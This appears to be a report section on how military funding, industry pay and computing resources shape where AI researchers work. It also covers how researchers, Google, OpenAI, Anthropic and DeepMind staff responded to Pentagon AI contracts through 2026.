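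University researchers with military funding can usually publish their work. Widder and colleagues note that Carnegie Mellon University, for example, requires by default that such funding leave researchers free to publish. The university allows restricted research in some semi-autonomous units, and in academic departments by exception.

Citizenship rules close many military jobs to foreign researchers. Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. Export rules also stop companies from sharing technical data about weapons with most foreigners without a licence. Basic research that a university intends to publish is generally exempt from the export rules, so foreign students can work on many military grants.

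These rules affect at least half of new graduates. People on temporary visas earned 50.4 percent of the computer science doctorates in the 2025 survey, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. Departments did not know the status of another fifth of graduates, so the true share could be close to two-thirds. Most graduates on temporary visas can work at a frontier company or a university but not at a weapons laboratory.

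Even so, citizenship rules explain only part of government's small share. Of the 1,515 US computing PhDs whose first jobs were known in 2025, 44 went into government. If about half of the 1,515 were citizens or permanent residents, government hired only about 6 percent of the people it had a real chance of hiring.

### Where new PhDs go

About 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004. By 2020 the share was close to 70 percent. It peaked in 2022 and has since fallen. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of norms in AI research, cites Ahmed and colleagues for the 2020 figure. The counts below come from the charts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

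| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The summary at the start of the AI Index chapter wrongly describes the share of graduates going to industry as flat since 2022. Their number was almost flat, but their share fell by 12 percentage points because many more graduates took academic jobs.

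Stanford HAI argues that figures on new AI PhDs' first jobs challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. This evidence is weak because the data leave out later moves. If a university hired ten new PhDs and lost ten experienced professors, the figures would show only the hires. The counts are also small because they include only graduates whose departments listed AI as their specialty and knew where they had gone. American universities awarded about 6,000 PhDs in 2024 in the broader group of subjects related to AI software.

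The move towards academia may also be over. Among the 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share of all new computing PhDs with known jobs fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025. AI specialists followed a similar path from 2022 to 2024, but may not have done so in 2025.

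### Who leaves universities later

The best evidence on researchers who leave comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers in the US between 2001 and 2021. It matched researchers' published papers to confidential Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings, so it could follow people who stopped publishing, which studies that rely on papers alone cannot do.

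The share of these researchers in industry, meaning any employer outside higher education, rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. That definition includes hospitals and any government laboratories in the data, so the study cannot show how many people left universities for military work.

In 2001, the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000, compared with $301,000 for the top 1 percent in academia. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, after adjusting for inflation. These totals leave out unexercised stock options, so the gap was probably larger. The data also end before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT, which may well have widened the gap.

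For ordinary researchers the gap was much smaller. Men in industry averaged about $158,000 between 2011 and 2021, against $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 against $77,000. Even these figures overstate what a professor would gain by moving to industry, because the academic averages include PhD students and part-time teachers.

More AI researchers left academia as industry pay rose. The share leaving each year grew from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it grew from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of those who left were still in industry five years later.

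After 2017, young researchers moved mainly to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of moves to such firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues connect the change to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and it works best with large amounts of data and computing power. Some of the rise may come from the 20-year cutoff. Google, founded in 1998, would have passed it in 2018, so people who joined the company before and after that year may fall into different groups.

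Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. Their data covered 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of such studies. The two projects used different data and both found that young researchers were more likely to leave, so that result is fairly secure.

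### What leavers produce

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Comparing them with academics who stayed put would have been misleading, because anyone who changes jobs may be at a turning point in their career. They then looked at how the difference between the two groups changed from the year before the move to three years after it.

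Those who went to industry became 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year. This was a fall of one-third, which implies that about nine in ten published each year before the move and about six in ten did afterwards. The number of papers fell by 65 percent and the number of patents rose by 530 percent. The percentage rise in patents is so large because academics file very few, and the chance of having any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. Earnings rose 63 percent more for those who went to industry than for those who changed universities, compared with 23 percent among scientists in general.

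Jurowetzki and colleagues found that the papers of researchers who moved to industry became less novel, less cited and less "disruptive" the longer they stayed there. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Companies may steer researchers towards safer or more commercial problems. They may also keep their best results secret, in which case the published papers get worse but the research does not. Some decline is also likely for statistical reasons. If companies hire researchers just after their most successful papers, the researchers' next papers will on average do less well wherever they work.

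Some researchers have avoided choosing between a university and a company by working for both. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics earned a growing share of their income from second jobs after 2017. In Fortune's 2025 interviews, some professors had seen no change in how often universities and companies agree on joint posts, but Bari thought joint posts were declining because companies now pay for full-time commitment.

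### Is it the pay or the computing?

Neither study separates the effect of pay from that of computing power. Akcigit and colleagues measured pay in detail and discuss computing as an attraction, but they did not measure how much computing each researcher could use. Jurowetzki and colleagues worked from publication records, which do not include pay or computing. The timing of researchers' moves does not help much to separate the two effects, because companies raised pay and bought more computers during the same years. The move towards big firms does not help much either, since they tend to offer more of both.

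One way to separate the effects of pay and computing power would be to compare fields. A theorist who works mainly with pen and paper gains little from a large cluster, while someone who trains language models can do almost nothing without one. If both groups leave universities at the same rate when offered the same raise, computing power is probably not what draws people away. Another way would be to check whether universities that buy a large cluster then lose fewer people than similar universities that do not.

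The computing gap also causes part of the pay gap. If a company spends $1 billion on training models, a researcher who makes the training 1 percent more efficient saves it $10 million. The same improvement on a university's $1 million cluster is worth $10,000. Companies with more computing power can therefore afford to pay more for the same researcher.

If computing power is the main reason researchers leave academia, governments could keep many of them there at their present salaries by funding a public cluster open to universities. If the main reason is pay, a cluster would help those who stay but would not stop many from leaving. Schneier, in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, doubts that universities should try to match company pay, partly because doing so would increase inequality within science, and would rather they gave junior researchers more resources. That seems right for the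 highest-paid researchers, since a university that paid one professor $1.94 million could have hired about 15 new assistant professors for the same money.

### How grants steer those who stay

Academics have to raise much of their research money themselves, and the military is the largest federal source in computing. In fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon paid for $1.15 billion of the $2.6 billion in federally funded computing research at universities, or 44 percent, according to *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, a table from the NSF's statistics center. The NSF paid for 35 percent. Across all academic fields, the Pentagon's share was only 16 percent.

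Suppose a professor wants to study why image-recognition programs fail in fog. The NSF might fund the work for its scientific interest. An Army office might also fund it if the proposal explains how the results would help drones find vehicles in bad weather. The professor could run nearly the same experiments with either grant and publish in the same journal. But with the Army's money, the test pictures would probably show vehicles from above, the students would learn to think about that problem, and the next proposal would build on the results.

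Widder and colleagues see this sort of steering in the Pentagon's calls for basic research too. They chose their documents as follows:

1. They downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals, dating from late 2007 to late 2023, from the US government's public grants website.
2. They kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon.
3. They dropped files that were not PDFs, most of which were budget sheets, instructions and templates. This left 7,187 documents.
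4. They used software to group calls with nearly identical titles, which revealed programmes that the Pentagon repeats, and to sort passages by topic.
5. They read closely from three repeated programmes for basic research, and from 101 DARPA documents that a search for "AI" turned up.

The repeated programmes show how the same call changes over time. In 2016 the neuroscience section of one faculty fellowship called for ways to help soldiers cope with sleep loss and for brain-machine devices to aid recovery from brain injuries. In later years most of the section was about AI, and the devices were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems. Another Army call, addressed to historically Black colleges, suggested that research on laser sensing could support artillery targeting.

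Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". In a grant call, the Pentagon praises a method for its successes, points out that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, usually military ones, and asks for research to fix this. A researcher who answers the call can regard the work as a general improvement to the method, while the Pentagon gets progress on the case it cares about.

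The same documents also show companies and universities influencing the Pentagon. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon criticised deep learning, the use of large neural networks, for its "crippling fragility", and several of the calls ruled it out. A few years later, the Pentagon's calls treated it as the obvious way forward. By then, companies and universities had made deep learning dominant, mostly without waiting for the Pentagon's approval. Techniques also tended to appear in calls shortly after they became fashionable among academics. Widder and colleagues accept this and call the relationship "mutual enlistment", in which each side draws the other into its plans.

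The strongest reply to Widder and colleagues is that military grants have paid for a great deal of open and widely useful research. Commercial dictation software grew partly out of military grants for speech recognition. More recently, DARPA awarded $18 million to a team that includes a Carnegie Mellon University researcher for work involving an artificial lung, which could help civilian patients as much as soldiers. Widder and colleagues could answer that usefulness to civilians does not make research any less useful for war, which is true of dual-use technology. But the civilian benefits make the moral case against taking the money harder to state, since refusing it would sometimes mean giving them up.

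Their study also covers only calls for proposals, not what the winners went on to do. Some professors may describe a project in military terms to win funding and then do the research they had already planned, as Haigh believes AI's founders did. One could test this with the method of the Air Force study by Howell and colleagues, comparing professors whose proposals narrowly won with those whose proposals narrowly lost. If the winners' later papers moved towards military problems and the losers' did not, the grants would have changed what the winners studied.

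### Benchmarks in language research

A funder can also influence how a whole field works, including people it never funds. Gururaja and colleagues (2023) studied this in natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with human language, in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Widder and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, say it showed that the Pentagon's switch from "patient" funding to benchmarks significantly changed the field's direction and culture.

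A benchmark is a shared test with a fixed set of examples and a way of scoring answers. For example, a funder that wants better translation software can give every team the same articles to translate, score the results, and use the scores to decide whose funding to renew. Under patient funding, the funder would instead pay a good group for several years and let it judge its own progress.

Agreeing on a benchmark in advance makes a funder less likely to face a dispute over how to test the results, as happened at the end of ARPA's speech programme in the 1970s. It also lets a newcomer with a better method beat a famous laboratory. But once other researchers adopt the same benchmark, work that does not improve the score becomes harder to publish, whoever funds it. A linguist whose promising theory lowers accuracy for the first three years would have done better before benchmarks.

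The Pentagon has itself criticised the reliance on benchmarks that military funders helped to spread. In 2010 DARPA asked for research on "visual intelligence" for a camera that could report on activities such as a person leaving a building. It complained that computer vision relied on statistics from benchmark datasets instead of models of how people perceive real scenes. Companies and civilian universities use benchmarks just as heavily today, so military funding is not the only reason the practice has lasted.

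### Carnegie Mellon's dependence on the Pentagon

Carnegie Mellon, one of the places ARPA turned into a centre of AI research, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to a 2023 university presentation cited by Widder and colleagues. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had committed more than $2.8 billion to the university since fiscal year 2008. Among highly selective private research universities, only the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (about $18 billion) and Johns Hopkins (about $15.5 billion) received more, and both run large laboratories for the military.

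A university in this position would find it very hard to adopt a policy of refusing military money, because it would have to replace two-fifths of its research budget or let go many of the people who depend on that money. The same pressure may affect where it draws ethical lines. Widder and colleagues describe a debate in the university's School of Computer Science that separated weapons research from other military research. Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, was not counted as weapons research because the university had not itself put weapons on it. One of the three, Sireesh Gururaja, was at Carnegie Mellon and acknowledges that military funding partly supported his work, though not this study.

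The 42 percent figure probably overstates how much an ordinary professor there depends on the Pentagon. A large part of the military money seems to go to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored research centre. The institute took in $148.8 million in grants and contracts in fiscal year 2024, according to Higher Ed Dive, while Pentagon awards to the whole university averaged roughly $170 million a year from 2008. The institute may also work for other agencies, so the difference between the two numbers does not show how much Pentagon money goes to the rest of the university.

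### What cuts to civilian science have changed

The cuts to civilian research that began in 2025 have made university jobs less secure, but some universities have lost much more than others. The Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research universities, reported in its *Federal Research Cuts One Pager* that NSF awards had fallen 50 percent in 2025 compared with recent years. The University of Wisconsin–Madison lost 17 percent of its federal research funding and 30 percent of its new awards that year, according to the Wisconsin Alumni Association (2026), and changed its offers to graduate students. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill lost 2.5 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, INDY Week reports, and its chancellor said at a public event that the drop was within the normal range. Congress and the courts reversed some of the cuts.

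Universities have also taken fewer graduate students. New graduate enrolment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fell by almost 20 percent, R&D World reports. In computer science, new doctoral enrolment fell 15 percent in 2025 at the departments the Computing Research Association tracks. Tighter budgets and trouble with visas probably each explain some of the fall. A lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason, because foreign applications had risen 88 percent since 2022 and domestic ones 44 percent. Fewer new students in 2025 means fewer new PhDs around 2030 for every kind of employer, including the military.

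Cuts to civilian science can make universities more dependent on the Pentagon even if its spending doesn't rise. If the NSF's support for computing research had been half as large in 2024, the Pentagon's share of the federal total would have been 54 percent instead of 44. The real change has probably been smaller so far, because universities are still spending grants from earlier years. A professor who loses an NSF grant would have good reason to look at the Pentagon's calls for proposals, but the funding figures do not show how many have done so.

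Military grants are also a risky alternative. The Pentagon was among the agencies that proposed capping their payments for universities' overheads, such as buildings and data storage, at 15 percent. The Army wants to cut its early-stage research by more than a quarter. Carnegie Mellon relies on military money more than most universities. Its president warned of "a marked decline in the pipeline of new federal research awards", and the university has since cut jobs.

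For some researchers, the likelier alternative is a job at a company. Computing PhDs returned to industry in 2025, the same year as the cuts, so the cuts may have pushed some of them there. But technology companies had laid off many people in 2022 and 2023, and a recovery in their hiring could also explain the change.

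## When do AI researchers accept or refuse military work?

In surveys from 2020 and 2021, most AI professionals and software engineers were open to some military work, but many objected to battlefield uses, and most objected to AI that kills without human supervision. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a letter against it, but in 2026 it signed a much broader agreement despite a letter from about 1,000 employees. At least three researchers have since resigned from its AI laboratory, DeepMind. AI researchers can refuse military work because they can usually find another job, but they have rarely stopped their employers from doing it.

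### What researchers told surveys

In the spring of 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked people with AI skills at American companies how they felt about working on AI projects that the Pentagon pays for. Of the 140 who answered that question, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

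The purpose of the project made a large difference. Aiken and colleagues gave each person one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Two were for software to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, two were for augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, and one was for office administration. When the project was for the US alone, 18 of 21 people were willing to work on the weather software and 8 of 19 on the headsets. The gap is only a rough estimate because the groups were small, and two more willing people would have raised the headset figure from 42 to 53 percent. Overall, willingness was significantly higher for disaster relief than for the battlefield, and the participation of American allies made no clear difference.

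Few people said they would resign or protest in public if their employer bid for a contract they disliked. More said they would avoid the project or raise their concerns with a superior.

Both supporters and opponents gave moral reasons. When asked for the best reason to work on a Pentagon project, 65 percent of respondents mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 59 percent mentioned doing harm when asked for the best reason not to. When people chose from a list of benefits instead, interesting problems ranked first.

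A greater threat from abroad would probably not win over many opponents of Pentagon work. Among people who felt negative about the work, 9 percent said such a threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 40 percent of those who already felt positive. But 45 percent of those who felt negative said they would be more willing if the project had no combat uses.

The survey's main weakness is that only 160 of about 4,000 people replied, or 4 percent. (A later summary, CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4 percent.) Those who replied resembled the rest of the industry in where they worked and how large their employers were, but they may have had different views of the military. When Aiken and colleagues removed the references to national defence from some invitations, the response rate barely changed, which is some evidence that the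 topic did not deter people from replying.

The think tank RAND ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021. It covered 1,178 software engineers at defence contractors and large Silicon Valley companies, and graduates of leading computer science departments. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reports that nearly 90 percent thought military force would be justified to defend the US and its NATO allies against aggression. But at least a third of the engineers at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. According to CSET, 71 percent of all respondents were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised.

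RAND's response rate was even lower, at 1.1 percent, so it must have invited more than 100,000 people. The Pentagon paid for the survey, according to a RAND planning document, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, so some of the Pentagon's critics may have declined to take part. RAND also asked about comfort rather than willingness, and an engineer might be comfortable with the Army using AI to check its invoices but unwilling to write the software.

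Earlier interviews suggest that private money made refusal easier. In 2016 Work interviewed twelve machine learning researchers in universities and companies, and found an aversion to military funding in both. One had left a non-profit organisation partly because it took military money. Another, at a company, thought corporate funding "dwarfs" anything the military would spend. Work suggests that researchers may have felt freer to voice their discomfort once they had alternatives. The interviews illustrate how some researchers thought about the choice, but the sample was too small to establish how common the aversion was, and the participants had recommended one another.

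These findings predate ChatGPT and are now out of date. In 2020, military AI was more often a separate project that an engineer could join or avoid. Companies now sell the Pentagon versions of the same general models that they sell to everyone else, so someone who makes Google's Gemini better at reasoning may also be improving a military planning tool, whether or not they would have joined a military project. Even in 2020, only 17 percent of Aiken and colleagues' respondents always knew who funded the projects they worked on. Researchers' actions are better evidence of what work they accept or refuse in 2026.

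### Project Maven

Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Several resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Not every company retreated from military work in 2018 as Google did. Some Microsoft employees asked the company that year not to bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing project. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the people who defend the country deserve good technology and that the company could influence how the military used it only by taking part. Microsoft bid for the contract and won it in October 2019.

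After the Maven protest, the Pentagon found other suppliers for the project, which grew into today's Maven Smart System.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged that decision in court. Employees of Google and OpenAI, its two main rivals, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits.

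OpenAI had publicly supported the same limits, but then signed an agreement that allowed all lawful uses. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. This was a partial victory for the critics, but it is hard to say how much was due to employees, because customers were complaining at the same time.

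The argument over the word "lawful" has practical consequences. Several American laws restrict government surveillance, but legal experts told Nolan that agencies can still buy personal data from commercial brokers. A model could then combine a person's purchases, movements and contacts into a detailed profile, and this would probably be legal. A former government chief risk officer, writing for CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that officials should ask whether a use of technology is wise as well as lawful, because laws inevitably lag behind technology. The Nation (2026) also raises a concern about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

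### Google's agreement and the people who left

Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract says that the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, also thinks Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. OpenAI's contract seemed somewhat stricter to him, although OpenAI had published only part of it.

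Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the agreement when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Google told staff it was proud to work with the US military. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 99,000 employees at the end of 2018 and about 190,000 in late 2025. These totals allow only a rough comparison of the protests, since some signatories may have been contractors.

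| Action at Google | People | Share of Alphabet's workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Letter against Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands | At least 2% |
| Letter against the classified agreement, April to May 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Petition for protection against layoffs, July 2026 | Over 4,500 | 2.4% |

A petition about job security attracted more than four times as many signatures as the letter about military AI (TechSpot, *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*, 2026). The 99.5 percent of employees who didn't sign the letter did not necessarily approve of the Pentagon agreement. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many had not heard of the letter or the deal, and signing a letter against one's employer carries some risk. But the protest was clearly smaller than the one in 2018, even though the company had nearly twice as many employees.

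Some of the objectors left. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop the agreement. In his spare time, he wrote a proposal for limits and oversight in government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner complains that the company never evaluated the proposal. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned because the deal lacked safeguards against "killer robots" and mass surveillance. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director had also left over the Pentagon contracts.

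Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. One of them, Sofia Liguori, had joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids, with no obvious connection to war. Biddle (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she began to have doubts when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply computing and AI to Israel. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holidays, and resigned about six months later.

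Andreas Kirsch thought Google had too little oversight to deploy AI safely in classified settings, and he doubted that it could develop superintelligence safely, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I Feel Ashamed of My Work"), a Chinese account of BBC interviews (王, 2026). Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts under the same process and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns.

The number of resignations over military work is uncertain. The BBC spoke to several people who had left DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Others may have kept their reasons private because DeepMind's contracts restrict what staff can say in public, a complaint that Wilkins (2026) describes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Liguori told the BBC that in principle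 she is never allowed to criticise Google. But many researchers who left AI companies in 2026 did so because they feared that AI might turn against humanity, so counting them as military objectors would inflate the total.

### The union filing

DeepMind employees in Britain have also tried to gain influence without leaving. On November 12, 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, says about 1,000 staff would be eligible. The campaign began after Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. Its organisers want the company to withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces. Google says it has negotiated in good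 faith, while the unions say it treated their talks as a formality.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers also want employees to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Granting this right would be easier for Google than giving up the military contracts. It would also do less to limit military work, because the company could assign someone else and because work on a general model is hard to separate from the model's military uses.

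A vote for the union would be limited evidence that staff oppose military work. Steinhorn puts the number of staff at 1,200, and the organisers hope that more than half will vote and that most of those will say yes. Just over 300 yes votes, about a quarter of the staff, could meet both goals, and some of those voters may care more about layoffs than about the Pentagon. Still, a recognised union could negotiate every year, whereas a letter is easy to ignore once press coverage fades. Recruiting may also become easier. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, into its British offices after a change in the law.

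### Movement towards defence work

Other technologists have moved closer to the military. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They included OpenAI's chief product officer and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces. A year later the Pentagon began recruiting young technologists for War Force, a programme of two-year jobs that offers access to policymaking and work of national importance, according to *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026).

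Neither example shows that AI researchers in general have become more willing. Four executives are a tiny and unusual group, and an announcement of new jobs shows what the Pentagon wants, but not who will apply. Start-ups may be better evidence, because Anduril and its competitors have raised billions of dollars and have had to hire engineers to spend it. But investment totals do not show how many of those engineers are AI researchers, or whether they turned down civilian jobs to join these companies.

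The shift toward accepting military work is clearest among companies. In 2018 Google was willing to lose a Pentagon contract for drone AI. By May 2026 it was one of eight large suppliers to classified networks, along with Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. A researcher who joined any of these companies to do civilian work may now be helping the military without having changed jobs.

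This partly reverses an older separation between defence and commercial technology. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how mergers reduced the American defence industry from more than 75 firms to five giants within about two decades. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, one of the Army's four new officers, blames that period for the split.

### How much leverage do researchers have?

One of two opposing views of these events is that AI researchers have a lot of power because they are scarce and have plenty of civilian jobs to choose from. Work's interviews and Google's retreat from Project Maven fit this view. Steinhorn applies it to DeepMind today and describes its managers as "timid" about opposing the union.

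The other view is that researchers have lost most of the power they had in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven, gives several reasons. Technology companies have laid people off and hope that AI can replace some of their engineers, so employees are less confident. After the Maven protest, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Technology workers have rarely had unions, because companies usually treated them well.

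Competition between companies weakens employee boycotts. When eight companies supply AI for classified networks, a boycott by employees of one will not deprive the Pentagon of it. That company's managers can argue that refusing would only give the work to a rival.

Anthropic's experience probably weakened employees' influence at other companies, because it raised the cost of refusing military work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a contract would earn a company $50 million and that each researcher who leaves costs $5 million to replace. The company loses money on the contract if more than ten leave. If refusing the contract would also cost it $500 million in other business, accepting is worse only if more than 110 leave. Each researcher would then have about a tenth of the influence.

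Google did not need the Pentagon's money. Its 2025 contract is worth at most $200 million, less than 0.2 percent of Alphabet's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Google seems more likely to have been motivated by fear of being treated like Anthropic and of falling behind competitors in government work than by the payment.

The two views are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of power. A shortage of researchers makes it easy for one person to leave, but changing a company's policy requires many people to act together. Turner and Liguori were both able to resign, but the contract continued after they left.

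Researchers also have less freedom to leave than they once did. Most software engineers who dislike military work can find an employer that does none. A specialist in training the largest models has perhaps a dozen possible employers in the US, and many of them have signed with the Pentagon. Anthropic is only a partial alternative, since it also had a Pentagon contract and objected to two uses, not to all military work. The specialist could move to a university, but would give up most of their pay and computing power.

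### The case for military work and the case against

The best argument for military work is that democratic countries sometimes have to defend themselves, and good technology makes them more likely to succeed. A researcher who thinks Ukraine is right to fight, and that someone should build the AI that keeps its drones on target, needs a reason to always leave that work to others. Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, similarly argues that a country that asks soldiers to risk their lives owes them the equipment they need.

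Supporters add that refusing may achieve little or make matters worse. They argue that if careful engineers stay away, the Pentagon will buy from less careful ones, noting that it continued its drone analysis after Google left. Engineers who take part can point out when a system is unreliable, and many of Aiken and colleagues' more positive respondents valued this chance to influence the Pentagon. Supporters also argue on democratic grounds that voters can remove a government that misuses its army but not the employees of a technology company.

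Opponents can accept most of this and still object to the 2026 agreements. Someone who helps build a missile-defence system knows roughly what it will do, but someone who improves a general model under an "any lawful purpose" contract doesn't know how it will be used, and will probably never find out if it runs on a classified network. Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI and little knowledge of that use. If so, the argument that taking part brings influence is much weaker, because participants can't correct misuse they don't know about.

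Reliability is a second concern. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google neither trains nor evaluates its models specifically for military use. The researcher accepted that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but worried more about precedent, because companies that hand over general models with few conditions may find it very hard to add conditions when the models are more capable.

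The democratic argument is also weaker for surveillance than for war. Voters can't judge what they don't know about, and secret monitoring could be used against the critics who would inform them.

Pentagon officials reasonably reply that no army can rely on a supplier that might withdraw its software during a war. This is a good argument against giving companies a veto over individual operations, but it is less convincing against limits that both sides agree on in advance, or against independent inspectors with security clearances. Turner's proposal was of this kind. He was willing for Google to work with democratic governments, but not for it to accept every demand.

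On balance, the case for military work is strong for defensive projects with a known purpose and weak for contracts that don't specify one. Respondents to the 2020 survey made a similar distinction. Most were willing to help with disaster relief, but fewer than half were willing to help with battlefield work.

### Sorting by values

People choose employers that suit their values, which economists call sorting. Researchers who object to military work leave employers that do it or never apply, so the remaining workforce is, on average, more willing to do it, even if no one has changed their mind.

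Opposition to military work can fall within a company because objectors leave, even if none of them change their minds. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers signs a Pentagon contract, and 240 of them object to military work, about the share in Aiken and colleagues' survey. If 15 percent of the remaining objectors leave each year, and the company replaces everyone who leaves with people who do not object, only about 106 objectors remain after five years. A survey would show that opposition had fallen from 24 percent to 11 percent, and managers might wrongly conclude that they had persuaded the objectors, most of whom would have left.

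Departures over military contracts affect safety as well as morale, because the people most likely to leave may also be the most likely to question an unreliable targeting system. Their departure also makes later contracts easier to sign. An objector therefore has to choose between contributing to work they think is wrong and leaving, which removes a critic. Sorting researchers by their willingness to do defence work also has an advantage, because people who believe in the work will probably do it better than people who resent it.

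There is some evidence that engineers choose between industries partly according to their values. In RAND's survey, almost 20 percent of engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent in Silicon Valley. However, veterans may also have contacts and security clearances that help them get defence jobs, so values may not explain the whole difference.

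Aiken and colleagues found that people who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts were more positive about such work, especially if they had taken part in it themselves. People may have chosen employers that matched their existing views, or they may have come to like the Pentagon more after working with it. Some respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected where they chose to work, which supports the first explanation. But opinions did not differ significantly between the East and West Coasts or between large and small companies, so any such sorting in 2020 had not divided the industry along those lines.

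A survey that followed the same employees for several years could distinguish sorting from persuasion. Researchers would ask for their views before their company signed a military contract, then record who left, where they went and whether those who stayed had changed their minds. Under sorting, objectors would leave at a higher rate than other employees and individuals' views would stay much the same, whereas persuasion would change people's views without making objectors more likely to leave.

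Employment records could provide a partial answer sooner. Researchers could use the method of Akcigit and colleagues to track people who publicly signed the 2018 and 2026 letters and compare them with similar colleagues who did not sign. Letters with anonymous signatures could not be used, and people who sign publicly may be unusually confident of finding other work.

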